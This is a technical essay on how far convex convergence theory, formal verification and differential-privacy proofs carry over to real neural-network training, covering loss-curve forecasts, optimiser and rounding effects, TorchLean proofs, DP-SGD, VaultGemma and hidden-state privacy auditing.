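Schaipp and colleagues showed that a convex loss with corners is enough to produce the sudden drop, which had seemed to need an explanation specific to neural networks, such as a loss landscape with a river running between steep walls. They ran gradient descent on a problem with two weights, where the loss is the largest error among 20 linear equations, and saw the same drop. The earlier example with the loss |w| shows why. A constant learning rate leaves the weight alternating around zero, but once the rate starts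 to fall, the weight can settle closer to zero.

An upper bound can have a certain shape only because its proof is loose. To rule this out, Schaipp and colleagues used a numerical method to construct the worst possible convex loss for a given optimiser and number of steps. In runs of 60 steps, the loss on these worst cases dropped in the same way.

In two other checks, the match disappeared. The first replaced the bound on the final loss with the standard bound on the best loss so far. The resulting curve looked quite different from real loss curves, so a theorem about the best or average step would not have predicted the effect of a cooldown. The second assumed that the gradients shrink towards zero during training, in proportion to 1/√t or 1/t at step t. The drop was then no longer clearly visible. The match therefore depends on gradients that stay large, either because the loss has corners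 or because the samples are noisy. Exact gradients of a smooth loss, by contrast, must vanish as the weights approach a minimum.

Schaipp and colleagues also used the bound to choose learning rates and trained models with them, which is a stronger test than a resemblance between curves that could be a coincidence. In one experiment, they had found the best learning rate for a run of 50,000 steps and wanted to continue to 100,000 or 200,000. The bound implies that the rate should fall to 0.525 of its value for 100,000 steps and 0.375 for 200,000. For models with 124 million and 210 million weights, lowering the rate this way reduced the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. The improvement is small, but getting it by training longer would have taken 6 to 7 per cent more steps.

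Another experiment tested whether the bound could predict the best learning rate for a linear fall over the whole run, given the best rate for a schedule with a 20 per cent cooldown. The bound implies that the second rate should be about twice the first. Training runs with the 124-million-weight model confirmed this factor almost exactly, so someone who knew the first rate could have skipped the search for the second. The linear schedule reached a loss of 2.9535, against 2.9660 for the best run with a 20 per cent cooldown.

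### From a bound to a fitted formula

Bu and colleagues replaced the unknown D, G and minimum loss with three constants fitted to the loss curve. They said explicitly that these constants do not keep the original meanings, so the fitted D̃, for example, is not the distance to any minimum.

The formula's constants were fitted on the first half of a training run, and the formula then predicted the loss in the second half. The tests covered an image classifier on ImageNet and a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, with several optimisers and learning-rate schedules. After a short initial period, the predictions had an R² of at least 0.95, so the formula accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the loss. When the schedule repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, the predicted loss rose and fell with it.

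For the final loss alone, the formula becomes simpler. If the peak learning rate is proportional to 1/√T and the schedule ends with a suitable decay, the final loss should be close to

L̃ + Q̃/√T

where T is the number of steps and L̃ and Q̃ are fitted constants. Bu and colleagues tested this in 240 runs, with models of up to 7 billion weights and between 100 and 500,000 steps. The formula extrapolated accurately to runs about 80 times as long as those used for the fit. They also chose a learning rate on a model with 0.1 billion weights and transferred it to one 70 times as large, where the losses again followed the formula.

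Other evidence on the learning rate is more mixed. Convex theory implies that the best peak rate falls as T to the power −0.5. Bu and colleagues cite earlier empirical studies with fitted powers of −0.125 and of −0.32 to −0.70. The theoretical value is within this range, but developers who fitted the power to their own data have often found a different value.

In ordinary training runs, the loss does not fall at the 1/√t rate. Defazio (2026), in *ScheduleFree+*, changed the optimiser to make training follow that rate. The classical theorem concerns the average weights, and Defazio reports that in ordinary neural network training these give terrible losses or fail numerically.

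ScheduleFree+ keeps a running average of the weights and computes each gradient at a mixture of that average and the current weights, for example 90 per cent average and 10 per cent current, so the average affects training throughout. Defazio found that, with this change, the loss after t steps closely follows a/√(t + b) + c, where a, b and c are fitted constants. For a model with 500 million weights trained on 500 billion tokens, a curve fitted to the loss between 5 and 15 per cent of the way through the run predicted the remaining 85 per cent almost exactly.

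The largest forecast so far is in *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which uses convex theory to derive the shape of a loss curve that models of different sizes should share once progress and loss are suitably rescaled. Bu, Han and colleagues applied it to MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights, of which 80 billion are active for any one token. Microsoft had published a formula for the final loss. They fitted the shape of the curve on smaller models and on the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 recorded checkpoints. The forecast was within 0.68 per cent of the loss at every later checkpoint and within 0.3 per cent at the end.

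These percentages make the forecast look a little more accurate than it is, because most of the loss is a constant that training cannot remove. Microsoft's formula puts that constant at 0.696 and gives a final loss of about 0.80 for a run of this size, so an error of 0.3 per cent of the total is about 2 per cent of the part that training can change. That is still an impressive forecast for a run with about 130 times the computation of the smaller ones.

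### How both results can be true

The failed and successful tests mostly concern different assumptions. The large values of L and the edge of stability undermine theorems that assume smoothness. The bound on the final loss doesn't require smoothness, so the loss may have corners as long as the sampled gradients stay bounded. A developer who wants a theorem that resembles real training may therefore do better with an older, cruder class of convex losses than with smooth non-convex losses, even though the latter sound closer to a neural network.

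The bound also requires much less than convexity everywhere. Bu and colleagues point out that the tangent inequality has to hold only between points on the path and between those points and the minimum. They cite experiments that make this condition more plausible. At the start of training, the loss often curves steeply downwards in many directions, but this negative curvature soon becomes small compared with the positive curvature.

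Even a perfect fit along the path would not show that training had found the best weights. In the theorem, w\* can be any reference point, including the nearest local minimum, as Schaipp and colleagues note. In the double well, for example, a run starting at 1.5 with a small learning rate stops at the local minimum at 0.946, and the curve is convex between these points. If w\* is that minimum, every inequality in the proof holds and the bound is valid, but if w\* is the deeper minimum at −1.047, the convexity inequality fails once x drops below about 1.

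However, convexity along the path may not explain the successful fits. The convexity ratio was negative for GPT-2 and ImageNet, yet Bu and colleagues got some of their best fits on a GPT-2 model and on ImageNet. These results do not contradict each other, because the experiments used different training settings and the ratio depends on the reference weights. But they mean that a good fit is weak evidence that the theorem's hypotheses hold. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the close match, and Bu and colleagues list the same gap among their limitations.

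The fitted constants also give reason for caution. Bu and colleagues fitted their formula for the final loss to published results from the Chinchilla project, a set of language models of many sizes. If L̃ were the lowest loss a model could reach, we would expect it to fall as models grow, but its fitted value is 2.016 for the model with 3.0 billion weights and 2.106 for the one with 4.5 billion. The fit for the largest model has an R² of 1.000, but it is a straight line with two free constants fitted to only three points.

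A formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues also describes the Chinchilla results well. In it, the reducible part of the loss falls as the number of tokens to the power −0.366, instead of −0.5.

| Training tokens | Loss from the square-root formula | Loss from the −0.366 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 4 trillion | 2.20 | 2.15 |

The formulas are almost indistinguishable at 40 billion tokens. At 4 trillion, their ranking has reversed and they differ by about 0.05, five times the improvement Schaipp and colleagues got from a better learning rate. A close fit to the data therefore cannot show which formula is right outside the data's range.

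If the loss were convex and D and G were known, the bound on the expected gap would hold without further experiment. A fitted curve, by contrast, passes through the middle of the data, so the real loss is sometimes above it, and nothing limits how far above it the next run may go. Replacing D and G with fitted constants makes the formula a much more accurate forecast, but removes the reason the original bound had to hold.

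### What would make a fit fail

Overfitting is one known cause of failure. When a model sees the same examples many times, its training loss can keep falling while its loss on new data rises. Bu and colleagues report that their formula still predicts the training loss in this case, but not the test loss. Schaipp and colleagues compare their bound with the loss on new text, and they consider this comparison reasonable for large models that see most of their data only once. The comparison would be less safe for a developer who was short of text and repeated it many times.

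The fit can also fail when the learning rate is too high. In the convex bound, a rate ten times too high gives only a worse result, but real training can diverge. In one of Defazio's experiments, an optimiser without momentum matched the version with momentum at low learning rates, got worse as the rate increased, and then diverged. A formula fitted only to the low rates would not have predicted the divergence.

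Even a run that recovers can depart from the curve. Schaipp and colleagues left one run out of a comparison plot because its loss spiked and recovered only late in training. Their formula cannot produce a spike with a constant G and a smoothly falling learning rate. Changing the data partway through training could also make the formula fail, though less visibly, because the fitted constants depend on the data and would no longer apply.

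Forecasts from small models to large ones need a further assumption. The shared curve in *Universal scaling law* has a fitted coefficient that balances the effect of noise against the distance still to travel. For a model with N weights, theory gives this coefficient as

η²TG² log(N)/D²

and the forecast treats it as the same at every size. Bu, Han and colleagues state that this is an assumption about the family of models and does not follow from convexity. They keep it approximately true by fixing the number of training tokens per weight, the shape of the schedule and the optimiser, and by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay together as runs get longer. If G or D changed with size in some other way, the small models could all lie on one curve and the large one could leave it, even if every loss involved were convex.

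## From the idealised update to the program that ran

A convergence theorem is about one update rule, repeated in exact arithmetic. The program that trains a large model departs from that rule in several ways, and each departure can violate an assumption of the theorem even when the loss has the shape the theorem requires.

| In the production run | Hypothesis it affects | Does a theorem cover it? |
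|---|---|---|
| Adam instead of SGD | Each step follows an unbiased gradient | Yes, for smooth losses and suitable settings |
| Muon instead of SGD | Each step follows an unbiased gradient | Yes for smooth losses, no for convex losses with corners |
| Weight decay | A run settles only where the gradient is zero | Yes with SGD, but not in the Adam theorems below |
| Gradient clipping | Sampled gradients are unbiased | Only with extra conditions on the noise |
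| Shuffled data | Samples are independent | Yes, for Adam on smooth losses |
| Mixed precision | Arithmetic is exact | Partly: rounded storage, but not rounded arithmetic |
| Fused GPU kernels | The program computes the gradient of the loss | Only for their definitions over the real numbers |
| Restarts after faults | The run is one unbroken sequence of steps | Yes, if the checkpoint restores everything |

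### The update rule

Adam has convergence theorems of its own. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, extends their 2022 result that Adam gets close to stationary points of a smooth loss under two conditions. The share of the old v that Adam keeps at each step, β₂, must be above a threshold, and β₁ must be below √β₂. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity on losses that meet the same assumptions. The threshold rises as batches get smaller, and the theorem alone does not show whether 0.95, a common β₂ for language models, is high enough.

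The theorem leaves out weight decay. A theorem about SGD can treat decay as a penalty inside the loss, but that equivalence fails for AdamW. Take the loss (w − 3)² and a decay strength λ of 0.5. SGD settles at 2.4, the minimum of the penalised loss. AdamW settles at 2, which is not a stationary point of either the loss or the penalised loss. The gradient of the loss there is −2. Adam divides it by its own size, so each step pushes the weight up by η, and decay pulls it down by 0.5 × 2 × η, which is also η.

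Clipping caps the length of each gradient so that a single odd batch cannot move the weights far, but it also introduces bias. Suppose the sampled gradient is −1 nine times in ten and 19 once in ten, for an average of 1. With a cap of 1, the average becomes −0.8, and SGD moves the wrong way. A proof has to exclude such cases, for instance by assuming that the noise is symmetric about the true gradient. ProofLoom's formalisation showed that the published proof for MARS left the cap out.

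Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, departs further from SGD. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix, averages recent gradients, and replaces the averaged matrix with one that has the same singular directions but stretches all of them equally. For a diagonal matrix, this means replacing each entry with its sign. Suppose the diagonal entries are a and b, the loss is |a − b| + |a + b|/2, and training starts at a = 2, b = 1. The gradient is (1.5, −0.5), so Muon without averaging lowers a and raises b by the learning rate η. When a is below b, it does the reverse. The sum a + b therefore stays at 3, and the loss never drops below 1.5, whatever the learning rates. SGD lowers the sum by η at every step while the sum is positive.

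Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues prove in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) that no learning-rate schedule makes Muon converge on every convex loss with bounded slopes. A correction called error feedback, which carries what one step discards over to the next, restores convergence, but it made Muon perform worse on image classification and language modelling. The convex bound whose shape matched real loss curves is for this same class of losses, so a developer who uses Muon can't rely on it. Parshakova and colleagues think Muon's success most plausibly has to do with smoothness, but when researchers measured real training, smoothness was the assumption that fit worst.

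### Data order and restarts

Theorems about SGD usually assume that the program draws each sample independently. In practice it shuffles the data and works through them in order, as Zhang and colleagues note of GPT-3. Each batch then depends on the ones before it. If there are only two batches, the first determines the second, whose gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers both ways of sampling, so for Adam the difference affects the proof more than the outcome. It matters even less for a language model that sees each document once, provided the documents are drawn independently from the source. It matters more in private training, where the privacy guarantee itself depends on random sampling.

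Large runs also stop when hardware fails and resume from a saved checkpoint. If the checkpoint holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the point in the learning-rate schedule, the resumed run is mathematically the same run. If the averages are lost, Adam's first step moves almost every weight by about η, however small its gradient. A theorem can still apply from the checkpoint onwards, but only to a new run with a new starting point and fewer steps. But if engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint after the loss spikes and skip the batches they blame, they are choosing the data based on the results, and the samples are no longer independent of the weights.

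### A step too small to store

Computers store a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, the string of binary digits that sets its precision. Float32 has 23 mantissa bits, while bfloat16, a format common in training, has seven. The next bfloat16 number below 1 is about 0.9961. If an update subtracts 0.001 from a bfloat16 weight of 1, the result should be 0.999, but the nearest bfloat16 number is 1, so the weight doesn't change.

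Let the loss be w²/2, the starting weight 1 and the learning rate 0.001. This loss is perfectly conditioned (μ = L = 1), and the contraction theorem guarantees that 1,000 steps of gradient descent bring the weight down to 0.37 or less. But if a program keeps the weight in bfloat16 and rounds to the nearest number, each step rounds back to 1, so the weight never changes. The theorem is true and the loss meets all its hypotheses, but rounding makes the program's update different from the one in the theorem.

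Rounding to the nearest representable number preserves a change only if it exceeds roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the weight. In this example the change is always 0.1 per cent, so the weight would never move, whatever its starting value. Lowering the learning rate can bring a run closer to the conditions the theorems assume, but it also makes rounding more likely to cancel the updates.

Real training shows the same effect in a less extreme form. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) compares bfloat16 with float16 in reinforcement learning on a language model. Float16's rounding threshold is an eighth as large as bfloat16's. After the first iteration of four optimiser steps, 1.16 per cent of the weights had changed in bfloat16 and 9.21 per cent in float16. The bfloat16 runs learned more slowly at first but usually caught up.

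The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in float32, where numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, and do the heavy computation with a bfloat16 copy. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) explains that the master copy lets small updates accumulate. In the example, the master copy reaches 0.998 after two steps, which rounds to 0.9961 in the bfloat16 copy.

The other remedy is stochastic rounding. The program rounds 0.999 down to 0.9961 with a probability of about 26 per cent and up to 1 otherwise, so the average result is 0.999. In a pretraining experiment in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, this brought bfloat16 weights close to the performance of float32 weights. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) combines it with AdamW and reports better results than with nearest rounding. The best learning rate also depends on the rounding.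 *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when a model with about a billion weights was fine-tuned, switching from nearest to stochastic rounding lowered the best learning rate to its float32 level. A rate worked out for exact arithmetic may therefore be too low for a program that rounds to nearest.

Stochastic rounding turns a systematic error into unbiased noise, which the SGD theorems allow, but lowering the learning rate η does not remove this noise. If the numbers near a weight are δ apart and its gradient has size g, one step adds rounding noise with a variance of up to ηgδ. Dividing by η² expresses this as noise in the gradient, σ² = gδ/η. The term Lησ² in the bound for smooth losses then becomes Lgδ, which does not depend on η. In *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, Xia, Massei and colleagues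 (2022) deliberately bias the rounding towards the downhill direction, and they prove that this typically helps gradient descent on convex problems.

*A Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Optimizers under Floating-point Quantization* (Tang, Li and Zou, 2025) gives the most complete theorem about rounded training. The theorem covers Adam and Muon on smooth losses. It assumes that only the master weights are exact, and that the working weights, gradients and running averages are rounded. Each rounded number must differ from the exact one by at most a fraction q of its value. To keep the usual convergence rate over T steps, q has to shrink as T grows. The third column below sets all constants to 1, so it shows only the rough scale.

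| Rounded quantity | Required q | Mantissa bits for 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's weights and v | 1/T² | 33 |
| Adam's gradients and m | 1/T | 17 |
| Muon's weights, gradients and average | 1/√T | 8 |

Bfloat16 has seven mantissa bits however long the run is, and with fixed precision Tang and colleagues can guarantee only that training gets near a stationary point. They note that the strictest requirement on the weights is a worst case, which could relax to 1/T if the weights stay bounded. In their experiments, moderate mantissa lengths were nearly as good as full precision, including for a language model with 26 million weights, and they list the reason as an open question. Their theorem also assumes that the arithmetic between roundings is exact and that Muon equalises the singular values exactly, whereas the real program equalises them only approximately.

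### Does the code compute the gradient?

All of this assumes that the program computes the gradient correctly. It does this by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss and applies a local derivative rule to each operation. For the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², the program first computes p = ab and then (p − 1)². At a = 2, b = 1, the slope with respect to p is 2. Multiplying by b gives a slope of 2 for a, and multiplying by a gives a slope of 4 for b. When one value feeds several operations, the program must add the slopes from each use. If it computes a² as a × a, each factor contributes a, and a program that kept only one of them would compute half the true slope.

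Certigrad was an early attempt to rule out such mistakes by proof. Selsam, Liang and Dill built it in 2017 in an earlier version of Lean, and proved that the random gradients it computed were unbiased estimates of the true gradient, which is what theorems about SGD assume. The proof was about real numbers, but the program ran in floating point and called an unverified library for its matrix arithmetic.

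George and colleagues prove a similar result in TorchLean for computation graphs, in which each node is an operation and values flow forward without loops. If every node's local rule is correct, the backward pass returns the derivative of the whole graph. Points where an operation has no derivative, such as a ReLU unit at zero, need separate conditions. The project's current description, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, reports a proof that the gradient rule is correct for each of the 166 inputs to the library's standard operators. The library rejects a certificate that only states that the code equals itself. The proofs hold over the real numbers and do not bound rounding error.

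The proofs also do not cover computation on the GPU. There, LibTorch, the C++ library underneath PyTorch, computes the values and local gradients, and TorchLean describes this code as a trust boundary outside the Lean proofs. Doing the arithmetic in Lean instead would be much slower. In one comparison by George and colleagues, a small controller-training task took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with float32 arithmetic defined bit by bit in Lean.

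Much of the GPU's speed comes from fused kernels, programs that carry out several operations in one go. A fused kernel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the result in floating point. In float32, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1. PyTorch's documentation, *Numerical accuracy* (2026), warns that mathematically identical computations may not give bitwise identical results. Training can be replayed exactly on different GPUs, as *TAO* (2025) notes, but this is considerably slower and takes considerable engineering work.

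According to TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, written for an earlier version of the GPU code, Lean proves that the definitions of fused and ordinary attention are equal. It also proves error bounds that apply if the hardware's basic operations match a reference model of float32 bit for bit. Tests support that assumption, but it is unproved. There are no proofs for mixed precision or for training across several GPUs, both of which developers use to train large models.

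### What happened to real-number proofs about finished networks

Researchers who verify finished networks met this problem first. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a verifier meant to prove that no small change to an image alters its label. They dimmed test images until the verifier only just accepted them, then searched for a small change that made the running network label the image differently. With 64 images and five PyTorch implementations of the same mathematical operation, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate ranged from one in eight to one in two, depending on the implementation.

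The failures can extend beyond borderline images. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a neuron that computes a sum whose result depends on the order of addition. Running on a GPU in PyTorch, one such network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when given them in batches of ten, but 0.11 per cent when given them one at a time. Each of the ten verifier set-ups they tested missed at least two of their backdoors.

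Both attacks involve an adversary. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested what happens without one, by searching for false certificates from a certifier that had been formally verified over the real numbers. On three ordinary networks, at the usual perturbation size, Murray found none among the test images. Murray then added huge constants to one layer and subtracted their effect in the next, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but magnifies rounding errors about a million times. The handwriting classifier kept 98.33 per cent accuracy, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For two other classifiers modified the same way, 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of certificates were false. The certifier could not distinguish the modified networks from the ordinary ones because it does not account for floating-point arithmetic.

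Rounding errors threaten proofs about training less than robustness certificates in one respect and more in another. A certificate covers every input in a region, so one bad input refutes it, whereas a bound on average loss can hold despite a small error. But errors can build up during training because each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times, while a finished network starts afresh with each input.

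### Joining the theorem to the program

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that your conclusions about a model will be "completely irrelevant" if you assume that floating-point numbers are basically real numbers. He is criticising proofs about model weights, but the objection applies equally to a convergence theorem.

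The reply is to prove a bound on the difference between the real-number computation and the program's. In an example from TorchLean's *Runtime Approximation*, one proof over the real numbers shows that a classifier's top label leads by at least 0.05, and another proof shows that rounding changes each score by at most 0.01. That label therefore still leads by at least 0.03 in the running program. Murray's repaired method bounds the rounding error for whole classifiers. It rejects every certificate he had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per input. The theory is checked in Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. Hatfield-Dodds is right that a real-number proof alone guarantees nothing about the program, but "irrelevant" is too strong, since the repaired method uses the real-number bound as one of its two parts.

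For training, the calculation is just as short if the update is a contraction. Suppose each exact step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most r, and rounding then moves the weights by at most e. The distance eventually settles at or below e/(1 − r). In the example with loss w²/2, r is 0.999. If the weight is stored in float32, e is about 0.00000003 and the weight ends within 0.00003 of the minimum. In bfloat16, e is about 0.00195 and the limit is 1.95. That limit is farther from the minimum than the starting point, so the combined theorem correctly gives no guarantee of progress.

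TorchLean's design keeps the pieces of such an argument apart. The runtime update is the operation that writes new values into memory, the ideal update is the mathematical rule it is meant to approximate, and the convergence theorem is about the ideal update only. A full guarantee would have to join the three theorems that TorchLean's developers sketch, and each is in place only for limited cases:

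1. Backpropagation computes the true derivative of the loss. TorchLean has a proof for its supported operations.
2. The update that the program executes stays within a stated distance of the ideal update. TorchLean has a way to carry error bounds through the backward pass and a bound on the rounding error of a single transformer block.
3. The ideal update contracts. TorchLean has a proof for plain gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses.

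Nobody has yet joined them for a large training run. Better error bounds alone would not be enough, because the short calculation above depends on contraction to shrink old errors. The double-well loss has no such contraction near its hump at about 0.101, so two runs that start a rounding error apart, on either side of the hump, end up at −1.047 and 0.946.

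## A privacy guarantee that needs no convexity, and one that does

Convergence theorems are hard to apply to large networks because they depend on facts about the loss that nobody can establish. Some theorems about training need no such facts, and the best example comes from private training, in which a developer adds noise to the gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any single training record. The standard privacy guarantee for this method holds for every loss function, and Google has trained a billion-weight language model with this guarantee. A stronger claim is that training reveals less about each record if the developer publishes only the final weights. The original proofs of that claim use the same contraction argument as the convergence theorems, and the claim is false for some non-convex losses.

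### What differential privacy promises

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, including personal information. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. Call two data sets neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours X and X′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

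Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small additive term δ. A smaller ε or δ means stronger privacy.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular record was in the training data, and let S be the set of models that would make the attacker answer yes. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who wrongly answers yes for 1 per cent of absent records can correctly answer yes for at most about 7.4 per cent of present ones, plus δ. This limit holds even if the attacker knows every other record and has unlimited computing power.

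The guarantee also holds under post-processing, so nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it unless they use the data again. It therefore covers every answer the model will give, whereas a bound on the average loss doesn't extend to individual answers.

### DP-SGD step by step

The usual method is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, which Abadi and co-authors introduced in 2016. Each step has four parts.

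1. Include each training record in the batch independently, with a small probability q. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as in SGD.

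The proof starts with the noisy sum. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record from the batch changes the sum before noise by at most C. The attacker therefore has to distinguish two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σC whose centres are at most C apart. With σ = 1, the best test that treats both errors equally is wrong at least about 31 per cent of the time. This bound does not depend on C or the loss function.

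The privacy proof holds whether the gradients come from a convex loss, a language model or a program that computes the wrong derivative, as long as each record's contribution depends only on that record and on earlier noisy results. A run can therefore meet its privacy guarantee even if the model learns nothing. The bias from clipping can break a convergence proof, but it does not affect the privacy proof.

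Sampling helps because most steps don't use a given record, and the attacker doesn't know which ones do. The last task is to add up the leakage over all the steps. Suppose each of 10,000 steps has ε = 0.01. Simple addition gives a total ε of 100, which is worthless as a privacy guarantee. A result called advanced composition gives about 5.8, while raising δ by one in a million, because the random leaks at different steps partly cancel. Programs called privacy accountants now compute tighter totals numerically.

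### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Training took 100,000 steps, with σ at about 0.61 and an average of 517,989 sequences per batch. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The guarantee directly protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or even a whole document, since a long document fills several sequences. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the standard bound for groups multiplies ε by seven, to 14, which raises the factor e^ε in the guarantee to more than a million. The guarantee gives no meaningful protection to a fact about someone that appears on hundreds of web pages.

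The value of δ gives weaker protection than it seems to. The mixture contained 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. An algorithm that published each sequence in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition and still leak about 1.4 sequences on average. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the two published numbers alone don't rule out such a failure.

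To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested produced some. We would expect this from the theorem for text that appears once. The result is also reassuring about repeated text, for which the theorem's guarantee is much weaker.

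VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, answered 11 per cent of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without privacy, answered 40 per cent correctly. The team put VaultGemma roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also reports lower factual accuracy in models trained with differential privacy. On questions about AI, VaultGemma's average score was 43 per cent, against 52 for Gemma 3 1B. The two models had different training recipes, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

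The guarantee also covers only the training data, so it doesn't protect secrets that users type into the trained model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with DP-SGD at ε values of 2, 4 and 8. Each time, they correctly matched all 1,500 new prompts to the model's sixth-layer activations.

### Releasing only the final weights

The standard calculation assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step. Most developers publish only the final weights, so the true leakage might be smaller. Researchers call such a reduction hidden-state amplification, and a developer who proved it could add less noise.

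Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) proved the first result of this kind in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*. They considered two runs whose weights start a distance d apart and then go through the same updates, each followed by fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation s. If no update moves two points farther apart, then after T steps the leakage from the original difference is at most proportional to d²/(Ts²). Leakage here means Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which converts into values of ε and δ. The worst case is an update that does nothing, because the difference stays at d while the noise accumulates.

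If the loss is smooth and convex, a gradient step with a learning rate of at most 2/L never moves two points farther apart. This follows from the inequality behind the sharper convergence rate, with μ set to zero. As a result, in a single pass through n records, one at a time, the privacy loss for the first record is only 1/n of the loss for the last, because the n − 1 later steps have obscured its effect. This holds even if the order of the records is known.

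Over many passes, training uses each record repeatedly, and each use can leak more information about it. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, showed that strong convexity keeps the total leakage bounded when training on the full data set. Each step adds a little leakage but also shrinks the differences left by earlier steps by a fixed proportion, so the total levels off, as rounding errors do under a contraction. For a loss with μ = 1, the bound after K steps is proportional to 1 − e^(−ηK/2). With η = 0.01, it reaches 99 per cent of its final value after 1,000 steps.

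Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity. They assumed a smooth convex loss whose gradients have length at most G, and a program that moves the weights back into a region of diameter D after every step. Two runs are then never more than D apart, so only the most recent steps count towards the leakage. The bound on leakage grows for about Dn/(Gη) steps and then stays constant, and they proved that it is tight up to a constant factor.

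The levelling-off can come late. With D = 10, G = 1, η = 0.1 and 10,000 records, it comes after about a million steps. With batches of 100, that is 10,000 passes through the data, far more than most training runs make.

Altschuler and Talwar thought convexity was probably essential to any such result. When a loss has several valleys, two runs on either side of a ridge move apart, as on the hump of the double well. Even on a convex problem, their theorem doesn't automatically cover DP-SGD, because clipping can produce gradients that aren't the gradients of any convex loss.

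### A loss that remembers every step

In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) settled the general question with a counterexample, a non-convex loss for which the final weights reveal as much as the whole history of the run.

The construction stores two numbers in a single weight. The tens and higher digits hold the evidence so far that the target record was in the data, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The remainder is the latest noisy sum. For example, let σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the weight be 230.9. The 230 represents evidence of 0.23, and the latest noisy sum is 0.9. That sum is slightly more likely if the record is present, so it adds 0.048, rounded to 0.05, to the evidence. The gradients therefore move the weight to 280 plus the next noisy sum. This change is far too large for one clipped gradient, so the construction divides it among many records.

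The attacker reads the total from the final weight. No test can do better than one based on this total, even if the attacker has seen every step. Annamalai ran DP-SGD 10,000 times on this loss, including the target record in half of the runs. At ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the measured leakage matched the standard bound, so hiding the earlier weights gave no extra privacy.

Nobody would train a model on such a loss, and Annamalai does not settle whether ordinary neural network losses can leak as much. But the loss is a counterexample to hidden-state amplification for all losses, so any proof of amplification needs an extra hypothesis that excludes it.

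Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, studied the effect of how often training uses the target record. They trained real image classifiers and let the attacker choose the target record's gradient, putting its full length C into a single weight. In a large network, the other records barely affect that weight. If training uses the target record at every step, the weight moves by C plus noise each time, and its total movement contains all the evidence from the separate steps. Hiding the weights from earlier steps then gives no extra privacy, even with an ordinary loss.

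Cebere and colleagues also studied a record used only at the first step, followed by up to 24 steps on a loss designed to preserve its effect. This loss has a ridge, and the gradients on its two sides push the weights in opposite directions. If the batch is large relative to the noise, the combined push keeps runs with and without the record apart, and hiding the earlier weights gives no extra privacy. With small batches, noise carries some runs over the ridge, and some of the evidence that the record was used is lost. The measured leakage then settles at a positive level below the standard bound, whereas with a convex loss it would keep falling towards zero. They point out that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a large batch, so the two results agree.

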